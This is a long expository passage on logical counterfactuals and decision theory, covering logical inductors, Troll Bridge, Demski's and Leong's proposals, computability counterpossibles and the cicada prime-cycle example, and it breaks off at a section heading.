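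Standard probability theory cannot represent a reasoner who is uncertain about logic, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, however long the proof. The proposal therefore needs probabilities for a reasoner who is still calculating.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductor gets such probabilities from a market. Each day, a program called the deductive process adds more theorems to a list. Traders, which are also programs, buy and sell shares in sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7.

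Suppose the price of some theorem stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem joins the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 by then. From that day on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so each new share adds 50 cents of profit, and the total profit grows without limit.

We value a trader's shares in every world that the listed theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth in these worlds never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with prices, which guarantees that suitable prices exist.

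The criterion also pushes the prices of related sentences toward consistency. If A and not-A both cost 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.40 and owe exactly $1 in every remaining world, so it profits without waiting for anyone to prove or refute A. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the criterion to Dutch book arguments, which defend the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that guarantee a loss.

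### Conditioning early and late

Let n be a number that a reasoner has not yet divided by 5. The reasoner knows that f(n) is the remainder and that g returns f(n) + 10. Suppose it gives each of the five possible remainders a probability of 0.2. Then:

P(g returns 11, given f(n) = 1) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1

P(g returns 900, given f(n) = 1) = 0 / 0.2 = 0

These are the answers we wanted, even if f(n) is actually 2.

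Now suppose the reasoner does the division. The price of "f(n) = 1" falls towards zero, and so does the price of every sentence of the form "f(n) = 1 and B". If the first price is a millionth of a dollar and the price of "f(n) = 1 and g returns 11" is a fifth of that, the conditional probability has dropped from 1 to 0.2. A trader could push that probability anywhere between 0 and 1 by changing a price by less than a millionth of a dollar. In the limit, the ratio becomes 0/0.

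Garrabrant and colleagues want a theory of logical uncertainty to give good answers to counterpossible questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The inductor's probability that the theorem is false goes to 0, and they had no guarantee that its probabilities conditional on the theorem being false would be reasonable.

An agent that conditions on its own actions meets this problem as soon as it can predict itself. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Abram Demski, in *Troll Bridge* (2019), derives exploration from the chicken rule in four steps:

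- Take an action if you can prove that you won't take it.
- Take an action if you give it probability 0.
- Take an action if you give it a probability below some small number ε.
- Take an action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules ensure that the agent can reason about every action without contradicting itself, and the last two ensure that it has some experience of every action. But all four give the agent a way to act without having judged the action to be good.

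### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll underneath will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. The agent can also take a worse route through a stream. In the simplest version, the only bad reason is that PA, the system in which the agent looks for proofs, is inconsistent:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
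| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Since PA easily proves that staying off the bridge gives 0, we can simplify the agent to one that crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" and otherwise stays off. This is essentially Eisenstat's first counterexample to the proof-length conjecture, with different payoffs and an added story. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat.

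Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We can show that PA proves D:

1. Suppose that PA proves D and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives +10, so PA proves this too.
3. PA can check that proof and follow the agent's code, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets both −10 and +10, so PA is inconsistent.
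5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves D, then D is true. Steps 1 to 5 used only the code of the agent and the troll, so PA can prove this conditional.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves D.

As in Eisenstat's original example, if PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing gives +10, so the agent stays off the bridge and gets 0.

Demski thinks the agent should be unsure whether the bridge would blow up. Instead it is certain, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe.

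### Why conditioning has the same problem

An agent that weighs probabilities should do better. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. With these payoffs, it should cross whenever it thinks the chance of an explosion is below 50%.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0 to everything that PA refutes, and follows these rules in order:

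1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of not crossing is 0, don't cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff given that action. If they tie, don't cross.

The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of rule 1.

Suppose PA proves D and the agent crosses. Then PA has refuted "the agent crosses and does not get −10", so this has probability 0. If crossing has a probability above 0, its expected payoff is −10, and rule 3 would keep the agent off the bridge. So the agent must have crossed because of rule 1, and the troll blows up the bridge. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves D, then D", and by Löb's theorem it proves D.

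The agent is now certain that crossing gives −10. It would still refuse to risk the explosion for a gain of 10 even if the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a point instead of ten. This looks like an outright mistake, because the agent can weigh risks and has no evidence that this one is large.

This agent can't avoid the mistake because it uses conditional probability. Once someone proves the material conditional "if A then B", the sentence "A and not-B" has probability 0, so P(B given A) is 1 whenever A has nonzero probability. This is true whether the conditional is spurious or sensible, and it remains true even though the agent doesn't know whether it will cross.

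One commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that the troll can adapt. For example, if the agent crosses when the payoffs tie, the troll can also blow up the bridge after a tie, and the proof still works.

In the version with a logical inductor, the agent explores and faces the problem repeatedly, and the bridge is destroyed if the agent crosses while exploring. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting +10 each time. According to Demski, who omits the proof, it eventually finds the Löbian argument and stops crossing, even though nothing about the bridge has changed.

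A troll can also keep an agent that learns only from rewards from crossing, by blowing up the bridge whenever the agent explores. But such an agent will cross if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, while agents that respect proofs refuse to cross regardless of their initial expectations.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Demski compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion, a standard objection to choosing actions by conditional probability. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Someone who conditions on smoking takes it as evidence of the lesion and refuses a harmless cigarette. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion.

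Not everyone thinks the agent reasons badly. One commenter argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, so it has proved that it is consistent, so it is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Each step is valid by Gödel's second theorem. Another commenter suggested that these conditionals are right for an outside observer, who would expect an explosion on seeing the agent cross, but wrong for the agent while it is deciding.

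Demski answered the first commenter with an example from chess. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. Her mistake is to treat the move as evidence about her skill instead of working out where it leads.

The commenter pointed out that a player whose skill varies from day to day might be right to avoid moves she would bungle on a bad day. Demski conceded this but still rejected the inference when it is circular, that is, when a move looks foolish only because foolish moves would follow it, and those moves are likely only because the first looks foolish. He also accepted that the agent that needs proofs might be reasoning sensibly, since it would never take a risk it couldn't rule out. That defense doesn't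 apply to the probabilistic agent, so the probabilistic agent is the better example to use against conditioning.

All these examples use the chicken rule or something like it. The rule blocks spurious proofs like those in the five-and-ten problem, but it exposes the agent to the troll. In 2019, Demski thought that avoiding both problems might require a full account of logical counterfactuals, or that Troll Bridge might be too hard.

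### Demski's subjective theory

Eisenstat had concluded instead that agents should use counterfactuals that are not conditional probabilities. Demski resisted this for a long time because nobody could say which counterfactuals were correct. By April 2021, when he wrote *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he had decided that asking for the correct ones was a mistake. Probability theory specifies which combinations of beliefs are coherent, but not which beliefs to start with. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals might set a few constraints and leave most counterfactuals up to the reasoner.

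The most permissive version has a basic conditional C(A|B), read as "if B were true, A would be true", and one axiom:

If C(A|B) and B, then A.

If a counterfactual's antecedent turns out to be true, its consequent must be correct. An agent can therefore test its counterfactuals about an action by taking that action. This agent can pass Troll Bridge, because even a proof that crossing gives −10 doesn't force it to lower its counterfactual estimate for crossing.

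But Demski thinks this version is too permissive. He argues that anyone whose counterfactual expectations differ from their conditional expectations will accept a Dutch book, and Eisenstat came to agree. So the two kinds of expectation should be equal, even though Troll Bridge shows that computing one from the other leads to trouble. His way out is to make them agree in real situations and let them differ inside a hypothetical:

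| Expected payoff of crossing | Conditional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| In the actual situation | +10 | +10 |
| Supposing that PA proves crossing gives −10 | −10 | +10 |

The second row is the supposition that begins the Löbian proof. Because the agent acts on the counterfactual value, it might cross for a good reason, so PA can no longer prove from this supposition that the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then does not apply, and the bad proof fails. The conditional value therefore also stays at +10, and nobody can exploit a difference between it and the counterfactual value.

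Someone still has to explain why the two values would agree. Demski hoped that the agent would learn this from experience, but Newcomb's problem shows a difficulty. Suppose the predictor is perfect, the closed box holds either $10 or nothing, and the open box holds $1. Some traders believe that the choice can't affect the boxes, and others believe that the prediction follows the choice. If the market gives a probability of 0.5 to the agent taking one box, their estimates are:

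| | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Choice cannot affect the prediction | 5 | 6 |
| Prediction follows the choice | 10 | 1 |

The agent takes one box and finds $10. The second group was right about that, but the first group concludes that taking both would have given $11. Nobody sees what taking both would have given. If the first group dominates the market, the price stays near 11, and the second group loses what it bet on 1. Demski looked for a way for the second group to profit and found none.

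Ordinary conditional bets avoid this because they return the stake if the condition turns out false. But a trader builds such a bet from a bet on "A and B" and a hedge on "not A", so a proof of "if A then not-B" makes the first part worthless, and the Troll Bridge problem returns. Demski therefore wanted a single contract that traders could not split into these parts. Its price would respond to what happens when A is true, but not to proofs about what would happen. He admitted that the idea sounded like a hack, and he had not constructed such a contract.

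One commenter raised a more basic objection. Suppose the agent's counterfactuals come from some system X instead of PA, and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X supports the usual logical inferences, we can repeat the Löbian proof inside X, and the agent again refuses to cross. Demski replied that X could be too weak for this proof, since counterfactuals about logic may have to break the rules of logic anyway. But he took the worry seriously, because a learning system might come to rely on something like PA even if nobody built it in.

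The same commenter thought that an agent that starts out expecting +10 from crossing was just lucky in its assumptions. Demski expected experiments to correct an agent that started out too pessimistic, provided it didn't fear an irreversible disaster. The commenter replied that an agent convinced that crossing gives −10 might be right about itself, since it would cross only for a bad reason. The commenter added that if nobody can find a faulty step in the Löbian proof, an agent that learns to reason well should learn to accept the proof.

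Demski did name a step to reject, the one from a proof that A and B are never both true to the claim that B would be false if A were true. Demski was right to question this step, since it produces the spurious counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem. But most proofs of this form support good counterfactuals. For example, if PA proves that g never returns 900 when f(n) = 1, we want to conclude that g would not return 900 if f(n) were 1. The subjective theory lets an agent reject the inference in the five-and-ten problem and accept it in this example, but gives no rule for deciding when to reject it. Demski had described the problem of counterfactuals as "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics, and later wished he had put it more modestly.

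### Leong's erasure

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) starts from the reasoner's information instead of the reasoner's probabilities. Leong proposes that when our knowledge leaves only one possible action, we forget enough of it to make several possible, then compare them. Each of these possibilities is fully consistent, whereas causal surgery on a decision describes someone who has a defector's character until the last moment and then somehow cooperates.

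In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are open to view. A perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that sees the million must be one that leaves the other $1,000 behind, so there seems to be nothing left to decide. Leong erases both what the agent will do and what it sees. Two consistent cases remain:

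| | Sees | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that takes one box | full box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent that takes both | empty box | $1,000 |

So the agent should take one box. But an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one, and the predictor still has to work out what the agent would do if it saw one. Leong has the predictor give the agent's program an input that represents a full box, which the program can process even if the situation never arises.

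Erasure also handles the choice between the $5 and $10 notes. An agent that knows it maximises money knows that it takes the ten. If it forgets this, and remembers only that it takes the five with some probability p, its expected payoff is:

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p

This is highest when p = 0, so the agent takes the ten without needing a chicken rule or exploration. Leong sees the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten what it will do.

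We can't always erase everything about the agent's choices. Suppose taking one box leads to a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and taking both leads to a choice between nothing and $10 million. Once the agent forgets that it prefers more money, the first choice no longer has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three choices.

The method works best when the payoff depends only on what the agent does or would do. Troll Bridge is harder, because the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. If the agent forgets its own code, it can no longer carry out the Löbian proof, but it has also forgotten what determines whether the troll blows up the bridge.

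Leong suggests replacing a function such as f with a similar function f′ for which f′(17) = 1, and making the same replacement in every process that depends on f. This supposition is consistent because such functions exist, and under it g would return f′(17) + 10 = 11. But he leaves open what makes f′ similar enough to f, and using the method requires knowing in advance whether h depends on f. He also describes logical counterfactuals as a matter of knowing which information to erase, but gives no general procedure for finding that information.

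### The epistemic criterion

The LessWrong post which found that surgery on one proposition spreads to arbitrarily many others proposes a simpler test. A logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if and only if the agent doesn't explicitly know that its antecedent is false. Explicit knowledge includes anything the agent could work out with negligible effort.

The author argues against surgery using the example of 2 + 2 = 5. We can rewrite almost any sum so that it contains 2 + 2, so changing this one fact would change nearly all of addition. To keep the result consistent, we would have to change the axioms, and we would then be describing a different system.

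The author therefore draws a graph of only what the agent explicitly knows and attaches hypotheses to it. An agent that has not factored 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 3 × 3,871 = 11,613 is not. But 11,613 is a multiple of 3, so it is not prime whether or not 3,871 is. A better example is the inference that 11,613 has exactly two prime factors, 3 and 3,871. This depends on the supposition, which is counterfactual because 3,871 is actually 7 × 7 × 79. Once the agent finds these factors, the supposition becomes invalid and the agent cuts it off from the rest of the graph.

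The change stays local only because the agent has not followed its consequences far. "3,871 is prime" contradicts arithmetic just as 2 + 2 = 5 does, and the agent avoids explosion because it hasn't noticed the contradiction. The author thinks this is enough for decision theory, because an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know what it will choose, so it can suppose any of its possible outputs.

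The criterion covers many decisions but excludes some of the hardest ones. In transparent Newcomb, an agent that sees the full box already knows what it will do. The criterion also excludes supposing that f(17) = 1 for anyone who can divide 17 by 5, although "g would return 11" still seems true to us. It doesn't help with Troll Bridge either, because the agent may validly suppose that it crosses but already has a proof of what follows.

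### Whose ignorance, and when

On all these accounts except the subjective theory, the answer depends on what someone doesn't know. For g this hardly matters, because anyone who knows its code will say that it returns 11 if f(n) = 1. The program h, which finds the same remainder by repeated subtraction, is different. Suppose again that the reasoner starts by giving each remainder a probability of 0.2, and that f(n) is actually 2:

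| What the reasoner has worked out | P(h returns 1, given f(n) = 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither output, and no connection between f and h | 0.2 |
| That f and h always agree, but neither output | 1 |
| That h returns 2, but not f(n) or the connection | 0 |
| That f(n) = 2 | close to 0/0 |

Each answer is correct for a reasoner in that position, and the probabilities don't determine which row to choose. If we think h would also have returned 1, we have to choose the second row, which means keeping the connection between f and h fixed while letting their outputs change.

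Leong accepts that the answer depends on the reasoner and gives an example with two people who each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if told either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice. Someone told the first fact treats the other's choice as fixed, while someone told the second treats it as following their own. If each hears a different fact, only one of them thinks their choices are linked.

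Logical inductors can disagree in the same way. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent and a predictor with separate inductors, one of which is very powerful but learns a series of random bits much later than the other. One inductor can already have learned that a supposition about one of these bits is false while the other is still uncertain about it.

Always consulting the same inductor on an early day may not avoid the choice, because a day that is early enough for one fact may be too early for another. Dividing 17 by 5 takes a few steps, while proving that f and h agree on every number requires an argument by induction. A reasoner will probably learn that f(17) = 2 long before it proves the connection, so there may be no day on which it is in the second row of the table.

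## What if a mathematical fact were different, from 2017

Ignorance of the mathematical facts cannot explain every logical counterfactual. Mathematicians have known since 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. They still ask which other problems a program could solve if it could solve the halting problem, and they have proved many of the answers.

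Scientists also reason from suppositions that seem impossible. *The counterpossibles of science* mentions claims about how a population would behave if rabbits came in continuous quantities, like water. The survey *Counterpossibles in Science* (2023) presented 86 biologists with two counterfactual versions of a well-known biological model. Many philosophers would call the antecedents impossible, but the biologists consistently judged the two versions differently.

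The clearest cases come from computability theory. An earlier paper with the same title, Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that some of its counterpossibles are plainly false. A problem is decidable if an algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer to every instance of it in a finite time. The halting problem is undecidable, and so are two others. The validity problem asks whether a sentence of predicate logic is logically valid, and arithmetical truth asks whether a sentence about the natural numbers is true. Jenny compares two conditionals:

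- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable.

The first conditional is true and the second appears to be false. Their shared antecedent is impossible because algorithms are abstract objects, which either exist necessarily or cannot exist at all. A god might know which sentences are valid without an algorithm, but could not find out by following one that doesn't exist. Because the antecedent is impossible, both conditionals are true on the standard account.

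### Reduction with an oracle

To tell the two conditionals apart, computability theorists imagine other oracles besides the halting oracle, each of which correctly answers every question of one kind. A problem X is reducible to a problem Y if a program with an oracle for Y could decide X. The halting problem is reducible to the validity problem:

1. Take any program and any input.
2. Write a sentence of logic that says "if a machine starts in this state and follows these rules, it eventually halts".
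3. Ask the oracle whether the sentence is valid.
4. If it is, the program halts. If not, it runs forever.

The reduction also works in the other direction, because a program that searches all proofs for a proof of a given sentence halts exactly when the sentence is valid.

Arithmetical truth is harder than the validity problem and can't be reduced to it. The usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable also shows that no program with access to a validity oracle can decide which programs with that access halt. But a sentence of arithmetic can express that a given one of these programs halts, so an oracle for arithmetical truth could decide this.

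This gives a precise rule. "If Y were decidable, X would be decidable" is true if and only if X is reducible to Y.

Jenny turns the rule into a version of the closest-worlds semantics, representing each world by the collection of problems that count as decidable there. If a collection contains a problem, it must also contain everything reducible to that problem, and if it contains two problems, it must contain the problem that combines them. The smallest collection represents the actual world. To suppose that Y is decidable, we move to the smallest collection that contains Y, which consists of exactly the problems reducible to Y. Nolan left the closeness of impossible worlds to our judgement, but in Jenny's version it follows from theorems.

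Sometimes there is no single closest world. Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proved in 1954 that there are problems A and B, neither of which is reducible to the other. Of the closest worlds where A or B is decidable, only A is decidable in one and only B in another. So neither "if A or B were decidable, B would be decidable" nor "if A or B were decidable, B would not be decidable" is true. Lewis treated the untossed coin the same way.

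These worlds also avoid explosion. The theorem behind the undecidability results is about Turing machines, a mathematical model of computation. To conclude that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, we also need the Church-Turing thesis, which says that Turing machines can decide whatever any algorithm can. This thesis fails in Jenny's impossible worlds, so the theorem can stay true in them, and they contain no logical contradiction. Supposing that a Turing machine solves the halting problem would be much more difficult, because that contradicts the theorem itself.

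### Whether mathematicians mean it

A vacuist could reply that mathematicians use these conditionals as shorthand for something else. Jenny considers seven such readings and rejects them all.

One reading treats these counterfactuals as strict conditionals, which are true only if the antecedent cannot be true without the consequent, but this conflicts with how they behave when a condition is added to the antecedent. A true strict conditional stays true whatever condition is added. It is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable, but this becomes false if we also suppose that arithmetical truth is decidable. Similarly, Goodman's conditional that the match would have lit if struck becomes false if we also suppose that there was no oxygen.

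Another reading replaces the impossible algorithm with a possible but very strange machine. It takes one minute over its first step, half a minute over the second, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. In that time it could list every valid sentence and so solve the validity problem. But there are undecidable problems A and B whose "yes" instances a program can list, although neither is reducible to the other. If the laws of nature allowed such a machine to solve A, they would presumably allow one to solve B, so this reading wrongly makes it true that if there were an algorithm for A, there would be one for B.

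The best alternative is that some algorithm would solve the halting problem if given complete information about which sentences are valid. This supposition is possible, and Jenny accepts that the alternative always gives the right answer, but he objects that we understand the counterfactual first. Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook, which trained a generation of mathematicians, introduces reducibility with a counterfactual. Rogers then relies on the reader's grasp of this intuitive notion to argue that oracle machines capture it better than a narrower formal definition does.

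Jenny concludes that vacuism would leave the field without a subject, because every undecidable problem would count as reducible to every other. He argues that philosophers should be too humble to accept this result about an established science. But the concession about information weakens the argument considerably. A vacuist can define reducibility with oracles and keep every theorem, but would have to say that Rogers introduced the idea with a misleading sentence. The examples still show that people can systematically distinguish good counterpossibles from bad ones, whether or not they mean them literally.

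### Thirteen-year cicadas

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) applies counterfactuals to arithmetic to show how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. It uses an example that Alan Baker presented in 2005, in which two subspecies of North American cicada have life cycles of 13 and 17 years. Ecological constraints limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas had predators with cycles of their own. Prime cycles such as 13 and 17 years keep meetings with these predators rare. For example, a 12-year cicada would meet a two-year predator every time it emerged, while a 13-year cicada would meet it only every second time, once in 26 years.

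If the primeness of 13 helps to explain the life cycle, then the cycle should have been different if 13 had not been prime. Suppose that 13 also had the factors 2 and 6. The procedure for working out what would follow has three steps:

1. Hold fixed the correspondence between the natural numbers and the cicadas' life cycles in years.
2. Make 2 × 6 equal 13 and keep the rest of arithmetic. If this produces a contradiction, keep less and try again. Stop at the largest amount that produces no contradiction, and if there are several, let the context decide.
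3. Change the physical facts to match the new arithmetic, keeping the laws of nature and the past as far as possible, and see what happens to the cicadas.

For step 2, Baron and colleagues introduce multiplication\*, which gives the same results as multiplication except that 2 and 6 give 13 instead of 12. In step 3, a period of 13 years then divides into six two-year periods. The 13-year cicadas meet two-year and six-year predators more often, so they don't evolve that cycle. The procedure also has to make some conditionals false, so they test it on other suppositions:

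| Supposition | Still 13-year cicadas? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 also has the factors 2 and 6 | no | 13 years no longer avoids predators well |
| 12 also has the factors 5 and 7 | yes | 12 years is an even worse choice than before |
| 13 also has the factors 19 and 23 | yes | the ecology rules out predators with such long cycles |

They then draw a graph of 20 propositions, each either true (1) or false (0), and apply the same surgery as in the firing-squad example. Let P be "13 is prime", Q "17 is prime" and R "a prime number shares no factor except 1 with any other number". These are the parents of S, "13 and 17 share no factor except 1 with 2 or 3", and the equation is S = min(P, Q, R). Setting S to 0 removes this equation and changes the cicadas' life cycles downstream. Removing the two-year predator also changes the life cycles, and the method treats this removal the same way as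 setting S to 0.

But the two cases differ in a way the graph doesn't show. In the firing squad, cutting the arrow into Bob's node was enough to let him disobey the signal. In the mathematical case, P, Q and R are all still 1 after the surgery, and together they imply S. The altered graph therefore describes a contradiction, and we avoid explosion only by not drawing the inference.

### Where to stop adjusting

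Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, objects that the change to 13 cannot be contained. She points out that multiplication\* gives two answers for the product of 2, 2 and 3:

2 × (2 × 3) = 2 × 6 = 13

(2 × 2) × 3 = 4 × 3 = 12

She concludes that 12 would equal 13, but this follows only if multiplication\* is associative, meaning that the placement of brackets makes no difference. Multiplication\* is an ordinary multiplication table with one entry changed. Such a table exists, so multiplication\* is not contradictory in itself, and we can keep it if we give up associativity.

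That would still be a large change. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one factorisation into primes, but under multiplication\* the same three primes produce both 12 and 13. Kasirzadeh asks what would then happen to other theorems and conjectures about primes. Baron and colleagues said the change would preserve the theorems of arithmetic apart from the disruption to 13's factors, but she is right that they don't say how far this disruption goes.

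It also isn't clear that the change would affect the cicadas. The sixth cycle of a two-year predator ends in year 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2, which is still 12, because multiplication\* doesn't change addition. For that cycle to end in year 13, we would have to change addition too, perhaps by making 10 + 2 equal 13. But 10 + 1 = 11 and 11 + 1 = 12, so we would also have to change one of those sums or give up the rule about brackets for addition.

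Baron and colleagues discuss the worry that such repairs would continue until almost all of arithmetic was different. They reply that we only need to remove the contradictions relevant to the question. For example, we can say that a bottle would not have broken if Suzy had not thrown a rock, without working out what would have stopped her. They answer Williamson's argument from 5 + 7 = 13 much as Berto and colleagues do, by holding less of arithmetic fixed. Similarly, when we suppose that John had worn a blue jacket instead of his green one, we don't conclude that blue is green.

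The jacket example is a good reason to hold less fixed, but the Suzy example doesn't justify leaving contradictions in place, because there is a consistent story in which Suzy doesn't throw, even if nobody tells it. Baron and colleagues choose to keep classical logic, so any contradiction left in the altered arithmetic leads to explosion, however unrelated to cicadas it seems. They mention logics that tolerate contradictions, but Kasirzadeh replies that we would still need a way to decide which contradictions to accept. A program also couldn't always carry out step 2, because testing whether a finite list of sentences is contradictory is equivalent to the validity problem.

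### Whether 13 is still 13

Tump (2021), in *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, argues that the altered structure is no longer the natural numbers, so the conditional is no longer about them. Baron and colleagues had considered a related worry, that we only imagine using the word "seventeen" for a different number. They reply that if 17 were not prime, it would still come between 16 and 18 and still be the number of the Star in a tarot deck. We can also stipulate that we mean 17, as the philosopher Saul Kripke said we can stipulate that we mean Nixon when we imagine a different life for him.

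This is a reasonable answer about reference, but Tump's objection also concerns structure. Even if we are still talking about 13, an operation that gives 13 for 2 and 6 may not be multiplication. In Peano arithmetic, multiplying by the next number means adding once more, so 2 × 6 has to be 2 × 5 + 2. Multiplication\* breaks this rule, and the rule is also why we can use multiplication to reason about repeated life cycles.

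There are other ways for 13 not to be prime. Kasirzadeh supposes that its only factor is 1, which would also make it not prime. A 13-year cicada would then meet even fewer predators, so it would keep its life cycle. This supposition arguably changes 13 less, because it removes one factor instead of adding two. The supposition about 2 and 6 avoids this objection because it specifies the new factors, which "if 13 were not prime" doesn't do.

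She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose multiplication\* because it gives the answer they wanted. They are fairly open about this. If every physical use of numbers had to follow the new arithmetic, gravity might change, galaxies might never form, and there would be no cicadas. So they hold fixed only the correspondence with cicada life cycles. They say they aim to assume that the conditionals about cicadas have the expected truth values and find out what we must hold fixed to get them. This method is useful for analysing an explanation we already accept, but we can't use it to answer a new question.

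### Explanations within mathematics

*A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. One example, as Kasirzadeh describes it, is that the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is always divisible by 6 because at least one of them is even and exactly one is divisible by 3.

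To test the first part, we suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even. We hold fixed the facts that the changed fact depends on ("upstream" facts) and as many of the numbers' intrinsic properties as we can, and let the facts that depend on it ("downstream" facts) change. A product of two numbers is even only if one of them is, so 503 × 504 is not even, and neither is (503 × 504) × 505. The product is therefore not divisible by 6, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

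Kasirzadeh replies that 504 = 252 × 2 is presumably upstream of the fact that 504 is even. If we hold that equation fixed and suppose that 504 is not even, then 252 × 2 is not even, so 2 is not divisible by 2. She also objects that the conclusion follows too directly to count as a consequence of the change. This second objection seems weaker, because we need the rule about even products to reach the conclusion. But the first shows that the procedure needs a definition of "upstream", and the obvious definition leads to a contradiction.

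Other critics accept that such conditionals can be informative but doubt that they are explanations. Lange (2021), in *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, argues that the counterfactual account makes explanation too easy and misses its direction, since one fact can explain another without being explained by it. Baron (2020), in *Counterfactual scheming*, agrees that the original view doesn't separate explanatory uses of mathematics from other uses, and proposes that a counterfactual explains only when it is an instance of a more general scheme. Povich, in *A Scheme Foiled*, criticises that proposal, but none of these objections shows that the conditionals themselves are false.

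### An order for problems but not for sums

In computability theory, unlike in the cicada example, nobody has to choose the order of dependence. An oracle for arithmetical truth would solve the validity problem, but an oracle for validity would not settle arithmetical truth. Provable implication gives no such order among the theorems of arithmetic, because each theorem implies all the others. Making facts about larger numbers depend on facts about smaller ones does not help either, because, as Kasirzadeh points out, the trouble with 13 already arises from the products of 2, 3 and 4.

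However, we can't use the order among problems to work out what would follow if f(17) were 1. The order compares whole problems, not single answers, and it puts all decidable problems, including the ones f, g and h solve, together at the lowest level.

The procedure of Baron and colleagues applies to f(17). We change one entry in the table of f's outputs, give up the part of f's definition that conflicts with the change, and keep both the code of g and 1 + 10 = 11, so g returns 11. For h, which works by subtraction, the result depends on which parts of arithmetic we keep. If we keep the subtractions, h still returns 2. If we keep the theorem that f and h always agree, h returns 1 and one of the subtractions has to change. Neither option keeps everything the other does, so under this procedure the choice depends on context.

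## Rules of inference with one antecedent, 2019

The first obstacle to surgery on a graph of proofs was modus ponens, which needs two premises at once.

In 2019, Donald Hobson removed this difficulty in *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, a series of three posts. Hobson rewrote logic so that every rule turns one proposition into an equivalent one. School algebra works like this. To show that 2(x + 3) − 6 equals 2x, we rewrite it as 2x + 6 − 6 and then as 2x, using only the previous expression at each step. Hobson hoped to use the new system to define logical counterfactuals by something similar to proof length, as in Garrabrant's conjecture.

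### Ten rules

The rules use ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ≡ for "is equivalent to". The letters α, β and γ stand for any expressions.

| | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α ≡ ¬¬α | two negations cancel |
| 2 | α ∧ β ≡ β ∧ α | the order in an "and" doesn't matter |
| 3 | (α ∧ β) ∧ γ ≡ α ∧ (β ∧ γ) | neither do the brackets |
| 4 | ¬α ∧ ¬β ≡ ¬(α ∨ β) | both are false if neither is true |
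| 5 | α ∧ ⊤ ≡ α | adding a truth changes nothing |
| 6 | ¬α ∨ α ≡ ⊤ | every proposition is false or true |
| 7 | ⊥ ≡ ¬⊤ | the always-false is the negation of the always-true |
| 8 | α ∧ (β ∨ γ) ≡ (α ∧ β) ∨ (α ∧ γ) | "and" distributes over "or" |
| 9 | ⊥ ∧ α ≡ ⊥ | adding anything to a falsehood leaves it false |
| 10 | α ≡ α ∧ α | repetition changes nothing |

There is no rule for the material conditional, because α → β is shorthand for ¬α ∨ β.

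We can apply a rule in either direction, to a whole expression or to any part of it, because replacing part of an expression with something equivalent never changes the truth value of the whole. For example, rule 2 turns ¬(p ∧ q) ∨ r into ¬(q ∧ p) ∨ r. Ordinary rules of inference don't let us rewrite part of an expression this way. From p ∧ q we can infer p, but from ¬(p ∧ q) we can't infer ¬p, since p might be true and q false.

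### A proof as a path

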